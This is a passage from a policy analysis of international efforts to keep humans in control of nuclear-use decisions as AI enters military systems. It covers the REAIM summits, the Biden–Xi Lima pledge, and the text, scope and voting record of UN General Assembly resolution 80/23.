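The explanations are compatible, since the allies may well have wanted to discuss legitimacy. Depp does not name the governments, but France and the United Kingdom are unlikely candidates because they had written the same clause with the United States a year earlier. The objection he describes also resembles the worry about legitimacy that Austria, Mexico and their partners had raised in 2022. A state without nuclear weapons would not have had to change any of its practices to comply with the clause, but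 it would have endorsed a statement about the proper way to decide on nuclear use.

If Depp is right, states without nuclear weapons caused the removal of a limit that many of them supported in substance. He thought the removal made little difference to American policy, because the Pentagon's 2022 review of its nuclear forces had already committed the United States to human control. It mattered more for other nuclear-armed states, which could now join the declaration without saying anything about their nuclear systems. Depp wanted Washington to raise the clause at the regular meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, or to build support for it among NPT parties so that they could press Russia and China.

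The measures that survived are general, but some are relevant. Under these, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", and states should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Staff should also have enough training to reduce the risk of automation bias, which the February version had not mentioned. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision-support software as well as weapons, so an AI model in an early-warning system would presumably be covered. The endorsing states also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they apply the measures, but the declaration has no procedure for checking compliance.

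### Summits that the military powers would attend

The State Department had released its first version in The Hague on the last day of a summit with a more general purpose, the first on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held on 15 and 16 February 2023. In 2021 the Dutch parliament had asked for something stricter, passing a motion that called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, as DutchNews reported in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The government instead organised the summit with South Korea and invited companies, researchers and campaigners as well as states.

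The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, explained the choice in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), saying, "If we leave AI to others, we are leaving our future to others." He described AI as a public matter as much as a commercial one. The outcome document adds the practical reason that most of the technology comes from civilian companies. A treaty among states that did not build or buy military AI would have had little effect on its development.

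South Korea had additional motives. After it hosted the second summit, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that the country was committed to continuing its leadership in setting norms for AI, and that Korean companies had used an exhibition at the summit to promote their products. As umbrella states, both hosts probably found a forum that included the United States more attractive than one that, like the TPNW, defined itself against the nuclear-armed states.

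Wide participation required a mild text. In the REAIM (2023) Call to Action, participants undertook to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when militaries use AI. They wanted human oversight that took account of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". An officer checking a missile warning faces such constraints, but the document does not mention nuclear weapons. It also warns that states that adopt AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, called the text "modest". Human rights experts and academics pointed out that it was not legally binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

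In return, the hosts won the support of both the United States and China. Just Security, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Hoekstra spoke of more than 60. The organisers had not invited Russia, according to TechSpot, a technology news site, and Israel attended but did not sign.

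The second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. This time the outcome covered nuclear weapons. In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action, REAIM (2024) participants called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and repeated the 2022 formula in full, from "all actions critical" to "employment". They added that this was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

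That qualification addressed the objection Depp had reported six months earlier. A government could now support human control and state in the same sentence that it still wanted nuclear weapons eliminated. Sixty-one states supported the document, including four nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and 57 that were not nuclear-armed. Dozens of states now shared a position that had begun as a promise three nuclear-weapon states made about themselves. South Korean officials told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the document covered much of the same ground as the American declaration. It went further on nuclear weapons, because the United States had removed the nuclear clause from its declaration.

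China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the resulting Blueprint. Fortune ran an agency report under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The headline overstates the document, which is not binding, bans nothing, and covers nuclear weapons in only half of one of its twenty paragraphs. A meeting two months later made clear that China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint did not necessarily mean it wanted machines to control nuclear weapons.

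### What China and the United States agreed in Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

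China's foreign ministry published its own account, which the newsletter Pekingnology reprinted in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024). The pledge is the same in both English versions, except that in the Chinese one the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner" after considering the risks. The Chinese account mentions nothing about military AI beyond the nuclear pledge, so the pledge is the only limit on military AI that both governments reported.

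The Lima wording is also much narrower than the 2022 wording, because it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the actions that inform or execute that decision. Software could detect an apparent attack, assess it, recommend a response and later transmit the order, as long as a person made the decision in between. A president who ordered retaliation after a false alarm would still have kept the promise. By contrast, Resolution 80/23, which the General Assembly adopted a year later, demands human control over the command systems.

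The difference in scope might help to explain why China could accept the pledge in Lima after staying out in Seoul, where the text covered warning and command systems. The forum may also have mattered, since China had recommended working through the UN at the 2023 summit. The substance was not entirely new to China either. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 position paper in which China called on every state to set up a mechanism for human accountability and said that military AI must never be used to start a war. They regard the Lima statement as confirming China's position on human control, but at the time of writing they did not know how the two governments would implement it, especially under President Donald Trump.

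### The nuclear-armed states outside the pledge

After Lima, four of the five nuclear-weapon states had made some version of the pledge. Russia has endorsed none of these texts. In May 2024, American officials had publicly urged Russia and China to make the same commitment as the three Western governments. Depp expected resistance from Moscow, which he said "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control". Russia's absence is the most serious gap in the pledge because so many of its warheads are on high alert.

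Of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, only Pakistan has accepted the 2022 wording. In March 2024 Depp found that India, Pakistan and Israel had neither made statements about human control of nuclear weapons nor signed the American declaration. Pakistan accepted the wording that September by endorsing the Seoul text. India, Israel and North Korea did not endorse that text or the outcome of the 2026 summit.

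In December 2025, the General Assembly addressed the pledge in the preamble to resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It took note of the Lima statement and of a French and British commitment that used the 2022 wording, and urged "other similar explicit declarations". It did not mention Pakistan, perhaps because Pakistan had joined a summit document, which is a weaker act than issuing a national policy.

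Votes do not reliably show what the remaining states think. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against resolution 80/23, but so did France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had already made the pledge. A state can vote against a resolution because of its other demands or because it objects to the General Assembly dealing with the subject.

### Military AI in the General Assembly

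Alongside the summits, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI in the military domain, 79/239 in December 2024 and its successor, 80/58, a year later. There they could reach every UN member, including states absent or excluded from the summits. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, argued in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that the resolutions complemented the summits rather than competed with them, since the same two governments backed both.

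The resolutions deal with military AI as a whole and do little about nuclear weapons in particular. Su and colleagues classify resolution 79/239 as a general initiative, not one of the few that directly address AI in nuclear forces. The main limit it sets is that military AI must comply with international law, including humanitarian law and the UN Charter. Su and colleagues doubt that this adds much in the nuclear case, because it is hard to imagine any lawful use of a nuclear weapon. In their view, rules on testing, staff training and accountability would be more useful, if states adapted them to nuclear systems.

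The Assembly addressed the nuclear question in a separate resolution, 80/23, which it adopted on the same day as 80/58. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls 80/23 the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. Keeping the two subjects apart let the Netherlands and South Korea gather support for general principles from states that disagreed about nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom, for example, voted against 80/23 but did not oppose 80/58 or abstain on it.

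The vote on the general resolution, 80/58, was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining. China, India and Pakistan were in neither group. Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes in favour, 49 fewer than 80/58.

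The American vote was a reversal, as the Biden administration had supported the first of the two resolutions in 2024. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes a wider shift under Trump from multilateral leadership on military AI to a more isolationist approach, both driven by competition with China. The American delegation told the First Committee that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects the American position with Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI and with the technology industry's dislike of international controls.

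The objection is exaggerated as a description of the resolution itself. The sponsors asked for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs for the Assembly to consider in autumn 2026. Delegations were to discuss the Secretary-General's report on military AI and the opportunities and challenges it described. But the agenda also included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", so the Americans had some reason to think that the sponsors hoped the talks would eventually lead to rules.

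The organisers scheduled the exchanges for June 2026. Under the resolution, they would formally produce only a summary. The summary could supply arguments for a later text, but it could not commit anyone to human control of nuclear weapons, and a state that stayed away or disagreed would be no worse off legally. The objection also concerned the governance of AI in general and did not dispute that people should take nuclear decisions, so the delegation could make it without going back on what Biden had agreed in Lima.

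### A Coruña and the price of participation

The compromise behind REAIM was under strain by the time the third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 had endorsed the outcome when the meeting closed. RSIS counted 40 endorsing states by 26 February, and an undated list by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), contains 45 states. The United States and China did not endorse the outcome.

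| Summit | States endorsing the outcome | Nuclear-weapon states among them | Nuclear wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 to just over 60, depending on the count | China, France, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Human control and involvement for critical actions |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the close, 45 later | France, United Kingdom | None |

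Pakistan joined again, so three of the nine nuclear-armed states endorsed Pathways to Action, the REAIM document from A Coruña. Pathways to Action says that decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It suggests crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation and mentions the possible arrival of artificial superintelligence, but it does not repeat the nuclear wording from Seoul. It lists General Assembly resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 among recent developments and omits 80/23, although the Assembly had adopted it at the same meeting as 80/58.

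The summits' own expert commission had recommended in September 2025 that states conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, but the outcome did not include this. RSIS found the omission unsurprising, reasoning that nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It pointed to the voting on resolution 80/23, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states had supported.

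This explains why a binding agreement was out of reach. It explains less well why the participants also dropped the non-binding sentence, which all three nuclear-armed states that endorsed Pathways to Action had accepted in Seoul. The December vote may have made the subject more contentious, and the drafters may have preferred to avoid it while support was already falling. Pathways to Action builds on the earlier outcomes and invites states to put their principles into practice, so a government could still invoke the Seoul clause, paragraph 5 of the Blueprint.

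Most of the hesitation seems to have had little to do with nuclear weapons. Delegates told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies, and doubts about the alliance's future, had made some countries reluctant to sign joint texts, as Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said in the Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

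Umbrella states still make up more than half of the endorsers. The Spanish list contains 22 NATO members without nuclear weapons, as well as Australia, Japan and South Korea. Poland and the three Baltic states are absent. They are among the allies most exposed to Russia and may have been especially unwilling to sign something that Washington had declined, though none of the reports gives their reasons. The list also contains Austria, Ireland, Chile and the Philippines, which have no nuclear protector and have long worked for disarmament, but not Mexico or Brazil.

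The hosts had made concessions from the start to keep the military powers involved. The Dutch parliament had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the government settled for a non-binding appeal. The Call to Action left out nuclear weapons, and the Blueprint added an assurance that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation. In Seoul this approach led four nuclear-armed states to endorse a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, which a treaty among non-nuclear-armed states could not have done. In A Coruña the hosts secured neither that sentence nor the support of the United States.

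Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, advise the middle powers to continue the summits and keep inviting the United States and China, without worrying too much about whether they take part. States such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have led the process from the outset. The summits connect UN diplomacy, which concentrates on restrictions, with armed forces that are already buying AI and want to use it safely. This advice seems right for training, testing standards and shared experience, since a group of middle powers can improve its own practice without Washington or Beijing. It is harder to apply to nuclear command, because only France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom among the 45 states on the Spanish list have nuclear command systems, and the states with the two largest arsenals are not on it.

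## The General Assembly resolution of 2025 and what it asks

Mexico took the subject of AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly, where nuclear-armed states have votes but no veto. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted Mexico's draft as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution is less than two pages long, and most of it is a preamble that gives reasons. The Assembly then sets out, in four operative paragraphs, what it wants from states and what it will do itself.

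### How Mexico drafted the text

Mexico submitted the draft on 16 October 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The UN General Assembly record lists ten additional sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, whereas states under a nuclear umbrella made up about half of the Stockholm Initiative's supporters in 2022. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

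Mexico had been consulting other delegations since July. When its delegate introduced the draft on 30 October, he told the First Committee "This is your text" and said it would need no extra money and create no new process, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Cost mattered because the UN was in a financial crisis. At its next meeting, the committee approved a Brazilian and Norwegian plan for an expert group on verifying disarmament, which the secretariat estimated would cost about $845,000 extra, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). The United States voted against that plan, citing the expense as one reason.

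The Assembly adopted the October draft unchanged, so states must have negotiated its wording earlier, on versions that are not in the official record. Delegates' remarks in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) give a rough idea of those negotiations. Egypt regretted that the text had given up "a considerable portion" of its ambition. Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced to win broader support, and Japan also welcomed the revisions. All three were probably describing the same changes.

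Parts of the final text seem to have come from this bargaining, though the record does not prove it. The request that governments report on their policies is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security". The preamble has a paragraph on how AI might help verify disarmament. The title refers only to "possible risks", and Egypt and Zimbabwe objected that the risks were real.

The rest of the preamble explains why the sponsors thought the Assembly should act. They cited a 1978 Assembly document under which all states should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war, which gives states without the weapons a basis for raising the subject. They then warned that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the information leaders receive and shorten the time they have to respond. They also listed technical weaknesses of AI systems, including malfunction, intrusion,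 bias and "hallucinations" (false outputs presented as fact). Switzerland thought this last passage mixed up the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI. That is a fair criticism, since an intruder can corrupt a warning computer that contains no AI.

### The four operative paragraphs

In paragraph 1 the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means that the demand also covers older automation. The paragraph does not prohibit AI in these systems. Acheson (2025) pointed this out in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, while urging all states to vote for the draft.

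In this paragraph of the resolution, the Assembly asks for both control and oversight but defines neither, and RSIS lists both among the questions that states still have to answer. In ordinary usage, controlling a system means being able to direct or stop it, and overseeing it means watching how it performs and correcting it. An engineer who reviews a warning system's errors every month oversees it but does not control what it does during an attack.

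In paragraph 2, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states to make and publish two commitments in their official policies and doctrines, unless they already have. The first is that NC3 systems containing AI would remain subject to human control and oversight. The second is that these systems would "not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments would also voluntarily inform "relevant forums" about these measures and how they implement them. The Assembly set no deadline, prescribed no format and did not name the forums.

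The most demanding word in paragraph 2 is "operationalizing", which means that governments should turn human control into working rules as well as affirm it. The 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed human control without explaining how officers or engineers would put it into practice. On a literal reading, even governments that have made the pledge still have something to publish, although they may well think they have already complied.

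The phrase "initiate decisions" is harder to interpret. The sponsors presumably meant that a machine should not decide on its own to use nuclear weapons. But initiating a decision could also mean starting the process that leads to one. On that reading, the Assembly wants to rule out even a warning system that automatically summons the president to an emergency call, though the president would remain free to do nothing. The sponsors probably did not want to forbid automatic alarms.

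In paragraph 3 the Assembly "stresses the urgent need" for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications and information exchanges that make governments less suspicious of each other. The work would take place within existing disarmament bodies, treaty meetings and regional forums. A delegation that raises AI at an NPT or TPNW meeting can therefore cite an Assembly text. The text contains no instruction to convene talks, and Switzerland complained that it was not concrete enough about how follow-up should proceed. In effect, the sponsors had given up a dedicated process in exchange for a draft that cost nothing. The Netherlands and South Korea, by contrast, obtained three days of talks through their general resolution on military AI.

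Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. This step is procedural, but it requires delegations to return to the subject within a year.

The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears in each of the first three paragraphs. It addresses the old worry that rules for handling nuclear weapons might legitimise them. Zimbabwe told the committee explicitly that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons".

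### What "demands" means in a text that binds no one

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can run its own affairs and recommend action to states, but it can bind states on only a few matters, such as the UN budget. So only paragraph 4 of the four, which begins with "decides", has a direct legal effect, and that effect is on the Assembly's own agenda. "Demands", "urges" and "stresses" introduce recommendations.

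The verbs still differ in political force. "Demands" is about as strong as the Assembly's language gets, and it implies that states owe compliance. "Urges" presses a government to act but leaves it free to refuse. "Stresses" draws attention to a need without asking any particular government to meet it. Other nuclear resolutions from the same session, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, use milder language. Japan's resolution on a roadmap to disarmament and the Austrian-led one on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons urge states and call upon them, but do not demand anything of them.

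Strongly worded Assembly resolutions have often failed to change what powerful states do. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, and Russia did not. The strong verb in paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23 also has less force because the paragraph does not specify who must maintain human control. The Assembly addresses particular states in paragraph 2, but only urges them to act.

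Repeated resolutions can help create customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and regard them as law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that Assembly resolutions condemning the weapons' use showed deep concern but did not establish a legal rule, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. Resolution 80/23 has the same weakness, since none of the nine states with NC3 systems voted for it. It is useful to its sponsors as a standard they can quote at later meetings.

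### Which states are "nuclear-weapon States"?

Paragraph 2 is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", a term that under the NPT covers only five of the nine nuclear-armed states. If the Assembly used the term in that sense, it did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything.

The Assembly's own practice supports the narrow reading. In the same session, it adopted Japan's resolution, which confirms that North Korea "cannot and will never be recognized as a nuclear-weapon State". It would be odd for the Assembly to treat North Korea as one in another resolution. The sponsors could have avoided the problem by writing "States possessing nuclear weapons". The Stockholm Initiative had used a similar phrase in 2020 to include all nine nuclear-armed states.

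The resolution never mentions the NPT, however, so nothing in it ties "nuclear-weapon states" to that treaty's definition. Its purpose also favours the broad reading, because a false alarm in India or Pakistan could start a nuclear war just as one in France could. Acheson and Klare both took the request to be addressed to nuclear-armed states in general. India and North Korea call themselves nuclear-weapon states, including in the committee the day before it voted, so they would struggle to argue that the term excludes them. Pakistan objected that states differ in how much they publish about NC3, which suggests that it thought the request might apply to it. Israel would find it hard to publish a policy on commanding nuclear weapons, because it does not acknowledge having any.

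The strict legal reading of paragraph 2 is probably safer, but it would exempt the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT from, at most, the request to publish and report. The demand for human control in paragraph 1 applies to systems and does not mention any class of states, so it covers the NC3 of all nine nuclear-armed states.

### Three scopes of control, tested on four systems

Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states now define the scope of human control in three ways. China and the United States agreed in 2024 to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom extend it to "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. In resolution 80/23, the General Assembly applies it to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole.

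The United States belongs in two of these groups. The resolution's preamble attributes the longer formula only to France and the United Kingdom, but the United Nations transcript shows that France repeated it on 31 October 2025 on behalf of both countries and the United States. The new US administration has therefore maintained the commitment to human control in its broader form. India and Pakistan used the narrow scope when they explained their abstentions. Both told the committee that humans should take decisions on nuclear use, but neither extended this to the systems behind those decisions.

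The formulas also differ in how large a human role they call for. "Involvement" in an action suggests taking part in it, while "oversight" of a system can be more distant. The Assembly's formula covers more equipment than the French and British one, but may call for less human participation in each step. The table applies the formulas to four kinds of system. The answers are interpretations, since no government has published its own.

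| System | Decision to use the weapons | Actions critical to informing and executing it | NC3 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks sensor alerts | Not covered | Covered if the ranking is critical | Covered |
| Drafts strike options | Not covered if a leader chooses | Covered | Covered |
| Routes messages automatically | Not covered | Covered if critical, but human involvement in each step is impractical | Covered; oversight is practical |
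| Passes on launch orders after leaders are killed | Depends on whether a surviving person decides | Ruled out if no person takes part | Ruled out if no person can control it |

A model might rank sensor alerts by how likely each is to be a missile, and officers might examine the top of the list but seldom reach the bottom. The Chinese and American formula doesn't cover the ranking, because nobody has yet decided anything about using a weapon. The French and British formula probably does, because a reflection ranked first could lead to an emergency call to the president. But a government could count an officer's check of the top few alerts as human involvement, even if nobody checked the lower-ranked ones. Under the Assembly's formula, oversight should at least mean that officers can see the unranked data and switch the model off.

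Software that drafts strike options comes closer to the decision. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian research institute, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network that suggests this use of AI is realistic. American sources discuss AI for decision support and integrated planning, Chinese sources for command and decision-making, and some Russian sources for planning retaliation. A president who picks from a list drafted by software satisfies the narrow formula, even if the software left out the option of waiting. Both broader formulas would cover the drafting stage. France and the United Kingdom would have to involve people in preparing the options, and the Assembly's demand would apply to the software because RSIS counts planning among the functions of NC3.

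The broad formulas could require too much human control over automated message routing. After a president gives an order, software may send it around damaged links in a fraction of a second. Choosing the route is part of executing the decision, and it may be critical, but no operator could approve each route in time. Requiring approval might prevent the order, or a later order to stand down, from arriving. Sensible human control would mean that people design and test the routing, monitor it and keep a manual alternative. This is closer to "oversight" than to "involvement". Checking that an order is genuine is a separate function and should be under stricter human control, because an error there could allow a forged order to cause a launch.

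The hardest case is a system that can pass on launch orders after an attack has killed the leaders. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter. By most accounts, leaders would activate it in a crisis, and if it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the command, a small crew in a bunker could send the launch orders. Because the crew decides, the system as described arguably meets all three formulas, though the crew would have little information beyond what the system gave them.

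A version without a crew would be different, because a machine would judge whether the conditions for a nuclear launch had been met. That judgement is critical to executing the decision, so the French and British formula would require a person to take part in it. The Assembly's demand would also rule the system out, since nobody could control it once it was running and its owners were dead. The Lima wording is less clear. The system's defenders could say that a human took the decision in advance by switching it on, though the better answer is that the leaders chose only a rule.

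The narrow formula therefore barely covers the first three systems, the ones armed forces are most likely to want. It mainly rules out a machine that decides to launch, which no government says it wants. The two broader formulas cover uses where AI is more likely to cause an error, but their key terms need definitions before an officer could apply them. They also apply only to the nuclear decision or its command systems. Pakistan objected that AI in conventional forces could also escalate a conflict, which neither the resolution nor the earlier pledges address.

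### The problem of checking

Critics of such pledges have two main objections: outsiders cannot verify them, and a human may merely approve what the machine recommends.

The objection about verification is largely correct. Satellites can be used to count missile silos, but not to find out whether a warning centre uses a trained model or what its officers do with the output. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learned could help an enemy attack those systems. Even then, the state could install different software after they left. According to ORF, non-nuclear-armed states that advocate disarmament argue that the difficulty of verifying how far states have integrated AI into NC3 makes states more suspicious of each other.

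The owners also have trouble checking their own systems. RSIS notes that an adversary could tamper with a model's training data, for instance to make it ignore a particular threat, and the fault might stay hidden until a crisis. A government could then sincerely declare that it controlled a system it misunderstood.

Russia raised a more basic difficulty. It told the committee that governments share no definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be "speculative in nature". This is a good reason to negotiate definitions but a weaker one to oppose the resolution, because paragraph 3 asks states to develop such common understandings.

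The second objection is about automation bias, and it applies even if a government is honest and its software works as intended. The invented warning system described earlier raises a false alarm about once in 27 years. If the officer on duty recognises 95 per cent of false alarms, one gets past the officer about every 550 years. If officers have come to trust the machine after years of reliable performance and recognise only 20 per cent, one gets through about every 34 years. In both cases a person must approve every warning, so the government could truthfully make the same pledge.

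The sponsors and their supporters have no complete answer to either objection, but there are four measures that could make a pledge mean more.

**Published doctrine** is the measure that the Assembly requested. It would give officers, engineers and legislators a rule to cite against a superior or contractor who wants to bypass it, and give other governments something definite to ask about, though it could not prove what happens in practice. To be useful, it would have to be more specific than the existing pledges, for example by naming functions that AI may not perform or stating that crews must always be able to see the original sensor data. A government could publish that much without revealing how its software works. China's objection that the resolution touched on sensitive matters such as NC3 suggests that some governments would resist even this.

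**Training and testing standards.** Armed forces can measure whether officers are merely approving the machine's advice by inserting false alarms into exercises without telling the crews and recording how many the crews reject. The exercises must also include realistic attacks, because otherwise a crew could score perfectly by rejecting every alarm. States could agree on the method and keep the results secret. Testing the software is harder because data on real attacks are lacking, so tests can reveal faults more reliably than they can confirm that a system works.

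**Minimum decision time.** A government could require a set interval between a machine's warning and any irreversible step, so that an officer or president has time to seek independent evidence and is more likely to catch an error. Outsiders could not observe such a rule directly, but they can sometimes observe the physical arrangements that make it credible, such as storing warheads away from missiles. This makes it the easiest of the four measures to check, and the most restrictive for states that want to be able to launch quickly. For an American president with less than 10 minutes to decide, a 15-minute minimum would in practice rule out launching before the attacking missiles arrive. The resolution mentions "shortened action and response windows" in its preamble but does not call for a minimum.

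Officers from different militaries could compare definitions, discuss how their crews handle doubtful warnings and agree to tell each other about certain malfunctions without sharing their code. Such talks would not prove that either side was keeping its pledge, and a government could use them to mislead. But they could correct a state's false belief that an opponent had automated its retaliation, which might otherwise push that state to automate its own.

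How much these measures can achieve without inspections depends on whether governments would gain from cheating. Under a limit on warheads they would, because hidden warheads add to a state's strength. Human control differs in one respect, because a crew that approves false alarms endangers its own country first. A government has good reason to prevent that even if nobody is checking, and shared standards could help it do so. Governments have more reason to cheat where automation might give them an advantage, such as a faster response or retaliation that an enemy cannot prevent by killing the leaders. ORF thinks that rivalry is pushing nuclear-armed states towards AI for reasons of this kind. In those cases a pledge without verification offers the least protection, and other states would have most reason to look for physical evidence, such as how quickly the missiles could be launched.

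## The vote of 2025 and the reasons states gave

The First Committee approved Mexico's draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour in either vote.

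Klare dates the committee vote to 6 November, but according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), it took place on 31 October, at the 22nd meeting. The United Nations records nine votes against in December, from the original eight states and the Central African Republic, which had not voted in the committee.

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had asked for recorded votes, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Delegations also voted separately on two paragraphs. The sixth paragraph of the preamble, on the technical weaknesses of AI systems, passed in committee by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. Operative paragraph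 4, which puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. In December each paragraph received 104 votes in favour. Delegations did not vote separately on paragraph 1, which contains the demand for human control.

### How each group voted

The counts below come from the committee's roll call, because the UN's account of the December meeting names only the states that voted against.

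| Group | UN members | For | Against | Abstained | No vote listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Other nuclear-armed states | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| NATO members without nuclear weapons | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Australia, Japan and South Korea | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| TPNW parties | 70 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| All others | 82 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 193 | 115 | 8 | 44 | 26 |

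The table includes Namibia among the states in favour, which gives the official total of 115. Four of the TPNW's 74 parties (the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine) are not UN members and have no vote. The table counts the Philippines and Thailand, which both voted in favour, as TPNW parties, although they are also American allies.

The vote on the resolution seems to have divided states with some stake in nuclear deterrence from states with none, although ORF describes the divide as one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Of the 32 states under the American nuclear umbrella, one voted in favour. Of the 126 TPNW parties and other states outside the umbrella that voted, 114 were in favour. The European Union split in the same way. Its four members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted for the draft, France voted against it, and the other 22 abstained.

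The groups that first brought technology into nuclear diplomacy also split. In 2020 fifteen governments in the Stockholm Initiative asked nuclear-armed states to protect their command systems from disruptive technologies. Five of the fifteen voted for Mexico's draft, nine abstained and Argentina voted against. Sweden, then outside NATO, helped to found the De-alerting Group in 2007. In 2025 Sweden, by then a NATO member, abstained, while the group's other five members voted in favour.

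The nuclear-armed states were also less favourable to Mexico's resolution than they had been to the 2007 resolution on alert levels. None of them supported Mexico's, whereas India and Pakistan had supported the 2007 resolution in the committee and only France, the United Kingdom and the United States had opposed it. The comparison is rough because the two resolutions asked for different things, but Mexico's was milder in one respect, since it did not ask states to make their missiles slower to launch.

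The few exceptions among the remaining states are hard to explain. Fiji and Mongolia, both TPNW parties, abstained without giving a reason. Argentina and Burundi voted against, also without giving a reason. Argentina was probably following the United States, since at the same meeting those two and Israel were the only states to oppose a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

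### Umbrella states that broke with their group

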